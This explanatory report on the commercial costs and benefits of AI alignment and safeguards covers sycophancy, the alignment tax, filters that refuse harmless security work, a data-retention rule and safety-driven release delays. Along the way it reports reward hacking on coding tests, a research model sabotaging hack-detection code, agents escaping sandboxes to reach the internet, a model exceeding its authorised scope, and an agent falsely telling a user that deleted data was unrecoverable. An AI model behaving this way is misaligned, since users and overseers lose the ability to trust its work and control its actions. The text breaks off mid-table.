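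False claims by coding agents should be easier to catch, because users can see whether a program runs. Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his deleted data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. But many faults don't stop a program from running, such as the security flaws that Baumann and colleagues found in agent-written code. A user may therefore stay pleased for years with an agent that wrongly says its code is secure.

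### When user preference is a good guide

In the earlier formula, ratings are more reliable when users can easily see how useful an agent is and when flattery has little influence on them. Their reliability varies a great deal from task to task.

| Task | What the user learns about the result | Is her preference a good guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a train | She soon sees whether the ticket is right | Yes |
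| Writing a small program for her own use | She can run it and see whether it does what she wants | Yes, except for hidden flaws |
| Summarising a report she won't read | She sees only whether the summary sounds convincing | No, unless someone checks a sample |
| Advising on a quarrel with a friend | She may never hear the friend's side | No |
| Writing advertisements for her shop | She sees the sales but not always what customers were led to believe | For her own interests, mostly; for her customers', no |

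How well an agent's work can be judged depends on the buyer as well as the task. An experienced programmer can spot flaws in code that a beginner would miss, and a company with its own tests can judge the code better than either. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she is lonely or distressed is poorly placed to notice that its reassurance is bad for her, even though she may be one of its most loyal users.

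Developers can also use better measures than button clicks. After the April update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to its expert testers' judgement. If it keeps this promise, it will sometimes have to reject a version that would bring people back more often. That may cost it less than it seems, since subscribers on a flat fee don't pay more for extra visits.

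## Do alignment training and safeguards make the product better or worse?

Training a model not to flatter users might make the product less attractive to buyers, which would be one form of the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on this tax to a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues.

The tax can take other forms. Alignment training can make a model worse at other tasks. Safeguards against misuse use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Customers may also have to prove who they are or let the developer keep their data.

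The alignment tax can also be negative. Suppose a consultancy gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and the agent completes 80% of them. Each completed task is worth $10, so the agent brings in $8,000. The developer then adds alignment training and a filter. The filter wrongly refuses five tasks a month, adds $50 to the bill and takes up $40 of staff time in identity checks. If the training lowers the completion rate to 79%, the consultancy ends up about $230 a month worse off. If the training raises it to 85%, because the agent misunderstands fewer instructions, the consultancy ends up about $370 a month better off, even with the filter.

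*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax on a model's reasoning as max(*J*₀ − *J*₁, 0), where *J*₀ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and *J*₁ is its score afterwards. Any improvement therefore counts as zero. A developer who wants to know whether safety training is worthwhile should use *J*₀ − *J*₁ instead, which records improvements as negative values.

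### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to continue text rather than do what people ask. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three ideas for other stories. InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, wrote the story.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained InstructGPT in three steps:

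1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to score answers. The gap between two scores gives the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. A gap of one point, for example, means a 73% chance.
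3. The model from step 1 answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to the version from step 1, since it could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with fewer of them is cheaper to run. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given examples to help it follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

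The alignment training also took little computing. The final step for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for what their customers wanted, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training a larger model.

But the first version of this training made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, French-to-English translation and choosing a sensible way to finish a passage. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text. InstructGPT then did better than GPT-3 at finishing passages but still somewhat worse at translation and reading comprehension. The raters liked it about as much as before.

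The remaining losses probably mattered little to customers. Such tests mostly measure classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' use of the models, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The researchers also suspect that the training taught InstructGPT to hedge too much, because they had told raters to reward modesty about what one knows. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately.

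InstructGPT is good evidence that teaching a model to follow its user's intent can make it a better product. It is much weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse, because its training put helpfulness first. InstructGPT usually did what the user wanted even when that was harmful, and when told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. The raters were about 40 contractors following OpenAI's instructions, rather than customers, and they agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

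### When safety training damages reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. They used two sets of 1,000 examples, one in which the model refuses after a short, fixed piece of reasoning and one in which it reasons at length before refusing. They measured the model's average score on three mathematics and science tests, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

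| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason at length | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason at length | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on brief refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After further training on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on brief refusals made the model almost perfectly safe by this measure, but it then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training, so no customer would want to buy it for difficult work. Training on reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still answered nearly a third of the harmful questions. With another reasoning model, training on these longer examples lowered the science test score by eight points and didn't reduce harmful answers at all.

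An earlier paper found that the same kind of reasoned examples could improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of their tests, although one has only 30 questions, so each additional wrong answer lowers a model's score by more than three points.

These results don't show that safety training must damage a commercial model this much. Huang and colleagues call their method simplified, and training on the brief refusals took only ten minutes. The training data contained nothing but refusals, so it's hardly surprising that the model's mathematical reasoning became less careful. OpenAI had already learned in 2022 to mix other material into alignment training. A developer would also notice a 31-point loss before release.

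The study also shows how easily harmless requests can be labeled harmful. One of its examples of a harmful question asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which a translator or language student might reasonably want to know. After training on reasoned refusals, the model still tried to answer but no longer found the right word, so its answer was less useful and no safer.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data "inevitably" imposes. That seems too strong for alignment training in general, since InstructGPT improved on one of the standard tests. But the survey also reports that existing remedies reduce the loss without eliminating it.

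Sun and colleagues claim to have removed it. In each step of training, they calculate which change to the parameters would most improve safety and which would most improve reasoning. If the safety change would undo some reasoning, they subtract the part of it that does so. Picture the two changes as arrows on a map, with better reasoning to the east. If the safety arrow points three miles west and four miles north, the method deletes the three miles west and keeps the four miles north. In symbols, if *s* is the safety arrow and *r* the reasoning arrow, and the two conflict, then the corrected arrow is

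*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

The model therefore learns less about safety from each example. To limit this loss, the researchers choose reasoning examples that conflict with safety as little as possible. The guarantee is only approximate, and it applies to small training steps. But Sun and colleagues report that the method preserved reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and that these models wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than models trained by other methods. If independent researchers confirm this, much of the loss of reasoning ability that Huang and colleagues measured came from a crude training method.

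### Reward hacking is a product defect

Developers train coding agents by rewarding them when the software they write passes tests. An agent can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a shopkeeper asks an agent to write a program that adds 20% tax to a price, and the tests try prices of $100 and $250. A reward-hacking agent might write a program that returns $120 for the first price, $300 for the second and a wrong amount for any other price. The program would pass the tests, but the shopkeeper would get the wrong total when she sold something for $40.

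Programmers complained that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took such shortcuts. Three months later, *Introducing Claude 4* reported that Anthropic's new models were 65% less likely to take them on tasks that invite them. The figure doesn't measure how common the shortcuts were in ordinary use. If the old model took them in 40% of the chosen tasks, the new ones would still have done so in 14%. But companies don't usually include a safety measurement in a product launch unless they expect customers to care, and the programmers' complaints gave Anthropic good reason to expect that.

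Reward hacking also distorts measurements of the alignment tax. Suppose an agent solves 70 out of 100 tasks and fakes another 10, so it scores 80. After alignment training, it solves 72 and reports that it failed the other 28. Its score has fallen by eight points, which looks like a tax, but its users get two more solved tasks and no fake ones. Unless the test catches the fakes, a buyer who relies on the scores would pick the worse agent.

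A developer that stops its model from cheating on tests, a defect customers complain about, may also prevent worse behaviour that they would never have noticed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), mostly at Anthropic, describe teaching a model about reward hacks, which are ways of cheating on tests, and then training it on real coding tasks where the hacks worked. They report that the model also began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers set up the experiment to produce hacking, so 12% isn't an estimate for commercial agents.

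### Filters and wrongful refusals

Safeguards against misuse are a harder case, because most of the people they protect aren't customers. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks what users send to a model or what the model writes back, and blocks anything it flags as dangerous.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested two Anthropic classifiers designed to stop people from getting help with chemical and other weapons. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported about 1% extra computing and a wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% for a new system.

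Much of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A very cheap check of the model's internal activity runs on every request, and only suspicious exchanges get a more expensive check. If the expensive check adds 24% to the cost of a request and only one request in 25 needs it, the average extra cost is about 1%, plus the cost of the cheap check.

If a developer spends $60 on computing for every $100 of revenue, a safeguard that needs 23.7% more computing costs it about $14, while one that needs 1% more costs 60 cents. Few customers would pay more for a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, so the developer would have to absorb most of the $14.

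A filter that wrongly refuses an average of 0.05% of requests can still refuse a few customers much more often. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from professional security testers. If all the wrongly refused requests were theirs, the filter would refuse half of what they asked for. Wrongful refusals also add up in long tasks. If an agent makes 100 requests in a session and each has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, about 5% of sessions will include at least one wrongful refusal.

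Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had broader safeguards. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and could pass a request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said the safeguards did this in under 5% of sessions. Some of those requests were presumably dangerous, so the safeguards wrongly intervened less often than that.

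Security professionals still complained. *AI Waves 13*, from the newsletter writer robotwave, reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team found Fable refusing anything remotely connected with cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that even a request for secure code could send him to the weaker model. If he is right, the safeguard discouraged people from asking for secure code. The classifiers also read the files, search results and stored memories that an agent uses, so they could block a task because of something the user never typed. Anthropic conceded that it had made the filters too strict and promised fewer wrongful refusals.

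Some of Fable's safeguards were invisible. The model gave a weaker answer instead of refusing, and did not tell the user. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. It said invisible ones could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly and interfere with very few harmless requests. The company apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff".

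The hidden safeguard was a bad tradeoff for customers because it gave them reason to doubt every disappointing answer. As alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, pointed out, a researcher who got a weak answer couldn't tell whether her idea had failed or the provider had interfered. She would have this doubt even if the safeguard had never affected her work. A visible refusal is annoying, but she knows about it and can use another tool.

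### The Fable 5 data rule

In June 2026, Anthropic also began requiring anyone using Fable or the more restricted Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days. The rule overrode the zero data retention agreements many companies had negotiated, under which a developer discards each prompt and response once its systems have processed them. According to Forrester, it applied even to customers who bought the models through other companies' cloud services. It changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their data.

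Anthropic gives its reasons in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across different sessions and accounts, each of which looks innocent by itself. A classifier that examines one exchange at a time and keeps no record will miss the pattern. It will also miss the use of stolen passwords and access keys, since a thief with a bank's key may send requests much like the bank's own. Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not argue that detection needed exactly 30 days.

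This safeguard has some direct value for customers, since a bank would surely like to know if a thief was using its account. But if Anthropic stored the bank's data, the bank had to tell its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. Regulated firms also have to control who sees legal advice, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, so an Anthropic employee couldn't simply open a suspicious conversation and read it. According to Help Net Security, such buyers understood the argument for monitoring but still could not use the models.

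#### What competitors did

Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes a report in which Anthropic conceded that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

OpenAI didn't follow Anthropic in keeping data for 30 days. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that OpenAI announced its own zero-retention option in August. The commercial cost of a safeguard depends partly on whether rivals adopt it too. If every leading developer had kept data for 30 days, a bank that wanted the best models would have had to accept that rule or go without them. With OpenAI's option available, the bank could buy from OpenAI instead, and Anthropic's monitoring would then not protect anyone from misuse of the bank's account.

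On 1 September, less than a month after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Companies would still have to keep their data for 30 days, but they could store it in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero retention. Willing (2026) describes this in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* as Anthropic backing away from the rule under pressure from businesses.

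That interim arrangement is the clearest sign of the problems the rule was causing. Anthropic had just argued that it couldn't detect the most sophisticated misuse without keeping data for a meaningful time, yet it agreed to go without that data for some customers for nearly three months. It may have chosen customers it considered unlikely to misuse the models, but someone could still steal a respectable bank's access keys.

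#### How the new system works

Anthropic began rolling out an early version on 23 November. Jon Turow, who leads its safeguards for these models, told Metz that software run by the cloud provider will occasionally scan the stored data for about 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds signs of an attack, it alerts the customer with details of the conversation. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't see the data.

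Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, which Turow expects to cost too little to matter. Staff may cost more, since Help Net Security points out that someone at the customer's company now has to handle the alerts. Many large companies will prefer to handle them in-house, because their security teams are already allowed to read the material. The system does not change the models' behaviour, price or usage limits.

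More than 100 customers helped design it, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Several praise it in Anthropic's announcement, and one says it lets the firm use AI in parts of the business where it couldn't before. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but this is still more direct evidence than a survey about trust, because that customer names a specific obstacle and what removed it.

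The new system may protect outsiders less well than the old one. When Anthropic held the data, its staff could investigate suspicious patterns themselves. Now they depend on the customer to investigate, and the customer's employee who reads the alerts might be the one misusing the model. An attacker who works through several companies' accounts could also be harder to catch if each company's data stays in its own storage.

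#### Did the rule cost Anthropic sales?

The rule very likely lost Anthropic some sales, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Mowshowitz, who partly blames the rule for the weak third quarter, notes that Anthropic discusses Fable's data retention on page 49 of the S-1. Metz doesn't identify the report containing the frank sentence about business success as the S-1, so that sentence shouldn't be read as a warning to investors about customers who had already left. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes another passage of the S-1, in which Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors, but that warning is about the pace of development, not this rule.

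The 13% fall in spending on Anthropic's tokens among businesses on Ramp came in September, the month eligible customers could first use Fable without the rule. If the rule had been the main problem, spending would probably have recovered then. The rule may still have contributed, since regulated companies take time to approve a new tool, but the timing makes complaints about the models themselves look more important.

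### What buyers would switch off

A simple way to sort this work is to imagine that every customer had a switch for each part of it.

Training an agent to follow instructions and not to fake its tests makes the product better for its buyer, and hardly anyone would switch that training off.

Many customers would switch off the filters against weapons and cyberattacks, or at least wouldn't miss them. A company that offers an agent to the public would keep some of them, because it doesn't want its own agent to help a criminal. For most other customers, the filters are a drawback, and the best a developer can do is make it too small to notice. Anthropic's weapons classifiers seem to have come close to this by 2026, but its cybersecurity filters had not, because attackers and defenders make so many of the same requests.

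Monitoring for misuse falls in between. Banks would keep monitoring that catches thieves using their accounts, as long as the banks hold the data, but they have much less reason to pay for monitoring that catches their own employees attacking somebody else.

The tax also depends on how much engineering a developer puts into reducing it, as it did for both InstructGPT and Anthropic's classifiers. The tax measured on a safeguard's first version is therefore a poor guide to what the tax will be a year later. But a developer under pressure from customers can also lower the tax by weakening the safeguard, and the customers often couldn't tell the difference.

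## Does safety work slow product delivery, and what does delay cost?

Developers have made some safeguards cheaper by spending more time on them, but a model earns nothing during testing. Wang and Soni, who reviewed a draft of Anthropic's prospectus for Reuters, report that some analysts doubt any leading developer would slow down, because that could give its rivals an advantage. If the analysts are right, the delay from safety work may cost a developer more than the work itself.

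### Why a few weeks might matter

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. A developer that spent those ten weeks on extra testing would have had to sell an older model in competition with all of these.

Customers can respond quickly to a better model. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use. Many of them can therefore spend less without cancelling. Anthropic also disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. In the draft that Wang and Soni reviewed, it told investors that new models drive usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at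 the frontier. In the public version, it warns that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

The figure for recent models overstates the cost of delay. A company that replaces all its models twice a year will earn nearly all its revenue from models less than six months old, even if its customers don't care which version they use. If Anthropic had released nothing new that summer, some customers would have left, but many would have kept paying for the old models.

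Customers don't always prefer the newest model. Mowshowitz says people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. A daily user of coding agents who writes Tech Trenches found that Opus 4.6 stopped following instructions within weeks, and he went back to 4.5. He is one customer, and a critic of Anthropic, but following instructions is alignment in its most basic sense. A developer gains little from releasing a model early if its customers return to the previous one.

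### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to be the first to build a very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

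Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win only by choosing a level below *s* − *d*. Winning is then worth almost *s* − *d* to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It will cut its precautions and overtake if

*s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *d*/*e*. This maximum equals the leader's lead *d* when *e* is 1, meaning that losing is as bad as a disaster, and twice that lead when *e* is one half.

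If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average lead between two teams is one third, so disaster happens two-thirds of the time. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, they both choose a safety level of one half, and disaster happens half the time. With five such teams, each chooses a safety level of only one fifth. The race is more dangerous when there are more teams, and when each team knows exactly how far ahead or behind it is. AI developers know their relative positions fairly well, since they can test each other's products.

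The commercial race is less extreme than the one in the model, which has one winner. Half of the American businesses on Ramp that pay for AI pay both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer that comes second for a month loses some sales but can lead again with its next release. The model also leaves out customers who pay more for a careful product.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accept that customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to be careful. But they argue that these reasons can be too weak when buyers can't judge safety, when the harm falls on others, or when being first brings a large advantage. Every company might then prefer that all of them be careful, but not want to be the only one.

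### What a month's delay costs

Suppose a developer earns $16.8 billion a quarter and its revenue grows by 45% a quarter, which Mowshowitz gives as Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026. (The amended S-1 has slightly higher ones.) Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month. If the company were a month behind where it would otherwise have been, it would earn

1 − 1.45^(−1/3) ≈ 12%

less that quarter, or about $2 billion. If it stayed a month behind for four quarters while growing at this rate, it would lose about $15 billion.

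The result depends heavily on growth. The table shows the loss in a quarter that would otherwise have brought in $16.8 billion.

| Growth per quarter | One month behind | Six weeks behind |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion (3%) | $0.7 billion (4%) |
| 45% | $2.0 billion (12%) | $2.6 billion (16%) |
| 144% | $4.3 billion (26%) | $5.7 billion (34%) |

Anthropic has grown at roughly the middle rate before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026), its run rate rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to over $9 billion in January 2026. That is about 50% a quarter. The highest rate is its growth from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Delay is therefore most expensive when a company is growing fastest, and hardly any company grows that fast for long.

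These are losses of revenue, and the loss of profit would be smaller. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If it could avoid all of these costs on $2 billion of lost sales, it would lose $0.9 billion in profit. But according to The Indian Express, Anthropic must pay for much of its computing power whether or not customers use it, so the lost profit would be between $0.9 billion and $2 billion.

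The calculation also assumes that a month's delay to a model sets back all of the company's revenue by a month. This is probably too pessimistic, because new customers would keep arriving and existing ones would find more uses for the models already on sale. If half the growth would happen anyway, the loss would be roughly half as large. A pause in training can also free computing power for customers, which would have been valuable to Anthropic in the spring, when it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to use Claude.

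Customers who find it hard to switch products will also wait longer for the next version. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that switching away from Claude Code stays costly for longer because companies have built the tool into their software pipelines and compliance procedures. Kharazian, however, warns that customers could move to Codex at almost no cost.

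The loss could also be larger than $2 billion. A customer who switches to a competitor during the delay may never return. Developers now use their models to help build the next ones, so a month's delay to one model may delay its successors.

### The delays of 2026

Routine safety work probably delays models less than the pauses do. In a week that Anthropic sampled in July, safety work used roughly 6% of the company's computing power for AI research, according to Wang and Soni. If a new model takes six months to develop and computing power is the only constraint, using that 6% to make the model more capable would bring its release forward by about 11 days.

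Monitoring models during training may slow delivery. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors models during training for attempts to gain unauthorised access, steal data or defeat safeguards. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. If running models were the bottleneck, work that takes ten weeks would take about 12.

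The longer delays came when developers stopped work or held back a model. The table's other sources are The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well.

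| What the developer delayed | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Too dangerous for the public |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning for models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence of alignment |
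| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Its models' breaches during tests |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | In tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model from theft and improve alignment |
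| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Still on hold on 30 November | To let safeguards catch up |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also said in September that his company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Holding back a finished model postpones sales immediately, while a pause in pre-training affects sales only when the resulting model would have been ready, which may be many months later. Companies can also make up some of the lost time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the six weeks. Amodei expects those projects to offset part of the delay but by no means all of it, and says he will extend the pause if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

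Outsiders can't check how long some of the delays were. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pre-training begins. The author believes that Anthropic did delay something, because the S-1 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a company could call a delay a safety measure when it needed the delay anyway, for instance because its chips arrived late.

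### Did sales suffer?

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is the best case for judging how delay affects sales, because the model existed but wasn't generally available to customers for about four months. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. Yet Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, and its share of businesses on Ramp roughly doubled between January and May.

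Anthropic might have grown even faster if it had put Mythos on general sale. But it was already short of computing power, so a more popular model might have produced longer queues instead of more revenue. It was also ahead of its rivals, so waiting was less risky than it would have been for a company in second place, as the race model predicts.

OpenAI's pauses came in a quarter when its sales reportedly grew fast and its share of businesses on Ramp held steady. But customers were buying models that OpenAI had trained earlier, so these figures don't rule out lost sales from the pauses. Most of any such loss would come when a future model was released late.

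Customers may also react to the prospect of delay. In September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to slow down, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some start-ups were worried. A start-up building a product for the next generation of models has good reason to worry, since it may run out of money before those models arrive. But a bank that needs its agent to behave the same way next year might welcome a slower pace.

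An event study of 30 November would reveal little about what the six-week delay cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that day, when Amodei published his essay on the delay, but according to Tech Trenches, index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Investors had also been able to read about a delay in the S-1 since October, before the shares started trading, so the price probably already reflected it.

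### Work that developers skip

A developer that skips safety work may have to stop later, when it has less choice about the timing. People who argue that safety work causes delay usually leave out this risk and compare a careful release with a fast one that goes well.

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every training run in which models used tools. Afterwards OpenAI had to stop many kinds of work at once, examine each one and rebuild parts of its research systems, which it says brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The August and September pauses totalled 25 days. A precaution that took five days would have saved time on average if it had reduced the chance of these pauses by more than 20 percentage points. This comparison leaves out the work of searching OpenAI's records for other incidents.

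OpenAI couldn't have known in advance which precaution to take, and developers can spend weeks preventing accidents that would never have happened. Even a well-prepared company will find new problems. After the September pause began, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training within 11 days, so this kind of testing doesn't have to take months.

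The GPT-6.1 Astra case is harder to fit into the argument that safety work slows products down. OpenAI shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. That is an alignment failure, and a business that gave the model access to its files would have cared about it. Testing revealed a problem the model already had. If better alignment training had prevented that problem, OpenAI could have sold the model in October.

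Safety concerns may hold back releases more often. Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say the gap between AI's power and people's control over it is widening dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). If staff are right that some models are too dangerous to release, a developer that neglects alignment could have very capable models it can't sell.

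In 2025, Anthropic argued that its promise not to release certain models without adequate safeguards gave it an economic reason to finish the safeguards in time, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. If the safeguards were late, it would lose customers while a finished model sat unused. This incentive works only if the company would hold the model back, and TIME noted that Anthropic could change the policy at will. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training.

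### Can software be both fast and stable?

Software companies have long faced a similar choice between releasing quickly and testing thoroughly. Google's DORA programme has studied this trade-off for over a decade by asking teams how often they release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, how often changes cause failures, and how quickly teams recover.

In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported that teams that did well on speed tended to do well on stability too. In DORA's 2019 survey, the best group released software 208 times as often as the worst group, and its changes were a seventh as likely to fail. One explanation is that these teams make many small changes, test them automatically and can quickly undo any that go wrong. A team that releases twice a year puts hundreds of changes into each release, so when something breaks, it has to search all of them for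 the cause.

The surveys show a correlation between delivery speed and stability, but skilled, well-funded teams may be better at both. The pattern also has exceptions. In DORA's 2024 survey, the second-fastest group had a failure rate of about 20%, twice that of the next slower group. In 2025, DORA found that teams that used more AI delivered software faster but less stably.

AI developers can copy some of these habits. They can run automatic tests for reward hacking or sycophancy throughout training, instead of finding these problems at the end. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update within days shows that a developer can undo a change to a hosted model. But a developer can't divide a large pre-training run into hundreds of small, easily reversible changes, and it can't undo a break-in or retrieve a stolen model. DORA's findings are therefore more encouraging about frequent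 updates to an existing product than about training a much more powerful model.

### Faster safety work

Models could also shorten delays by doing some of the safety work. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei says this scale is typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry. Claude is also helping to write replacements for outside software that Anthropic depends on. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon.

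Anthropic's August 2026 research on automated alignment research suggests that alignment work could speed up in the same way, with models running experiments that people would otherwise run. But if they speed up capabilities work just as much, developers will have more powerful systems to align and no extra time to align them. People also have to check the results, and a model with a hidden fault may be a poor choice for finding that fault in other models.

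To give safety work a head start, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make future models more capable. During those two weeks, staff can use the model for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety, and that the announcement doesn't commit anyone to checking that Anthropic waits the 14 days.

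For now, safety work takes a lot of people's time. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to it, including some of its senior technical leaders. That is about 2% of its 5,300 staff, but the loss to product development is greater than 2% if they would otherwise have built the next model.

### Delaying together

If all developers delay together, none of them loses its lead. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordination would give developers time for alignment "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some revenue would still arrive later, because all customers would have to wait for better models, but no developer would lose customers to a rival that hadn't waited.

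Companies might want to delay releases for safety and still fail to do it. For example, suppose two equal developers can each delay a release by a month to make it safer. Delaying costs a developer $0.5 billion in postponed sales, plus another $1.5 billion in sales lost to its rival if the rival doesn't delay too. The extra safety work cuts the developer's expected accident costs by $1 billion and its rival's by $0.5 billion, because customers blame the whole industry for accidents.

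| | Developer A's gain | Developer B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither delays | $0 | $0 |
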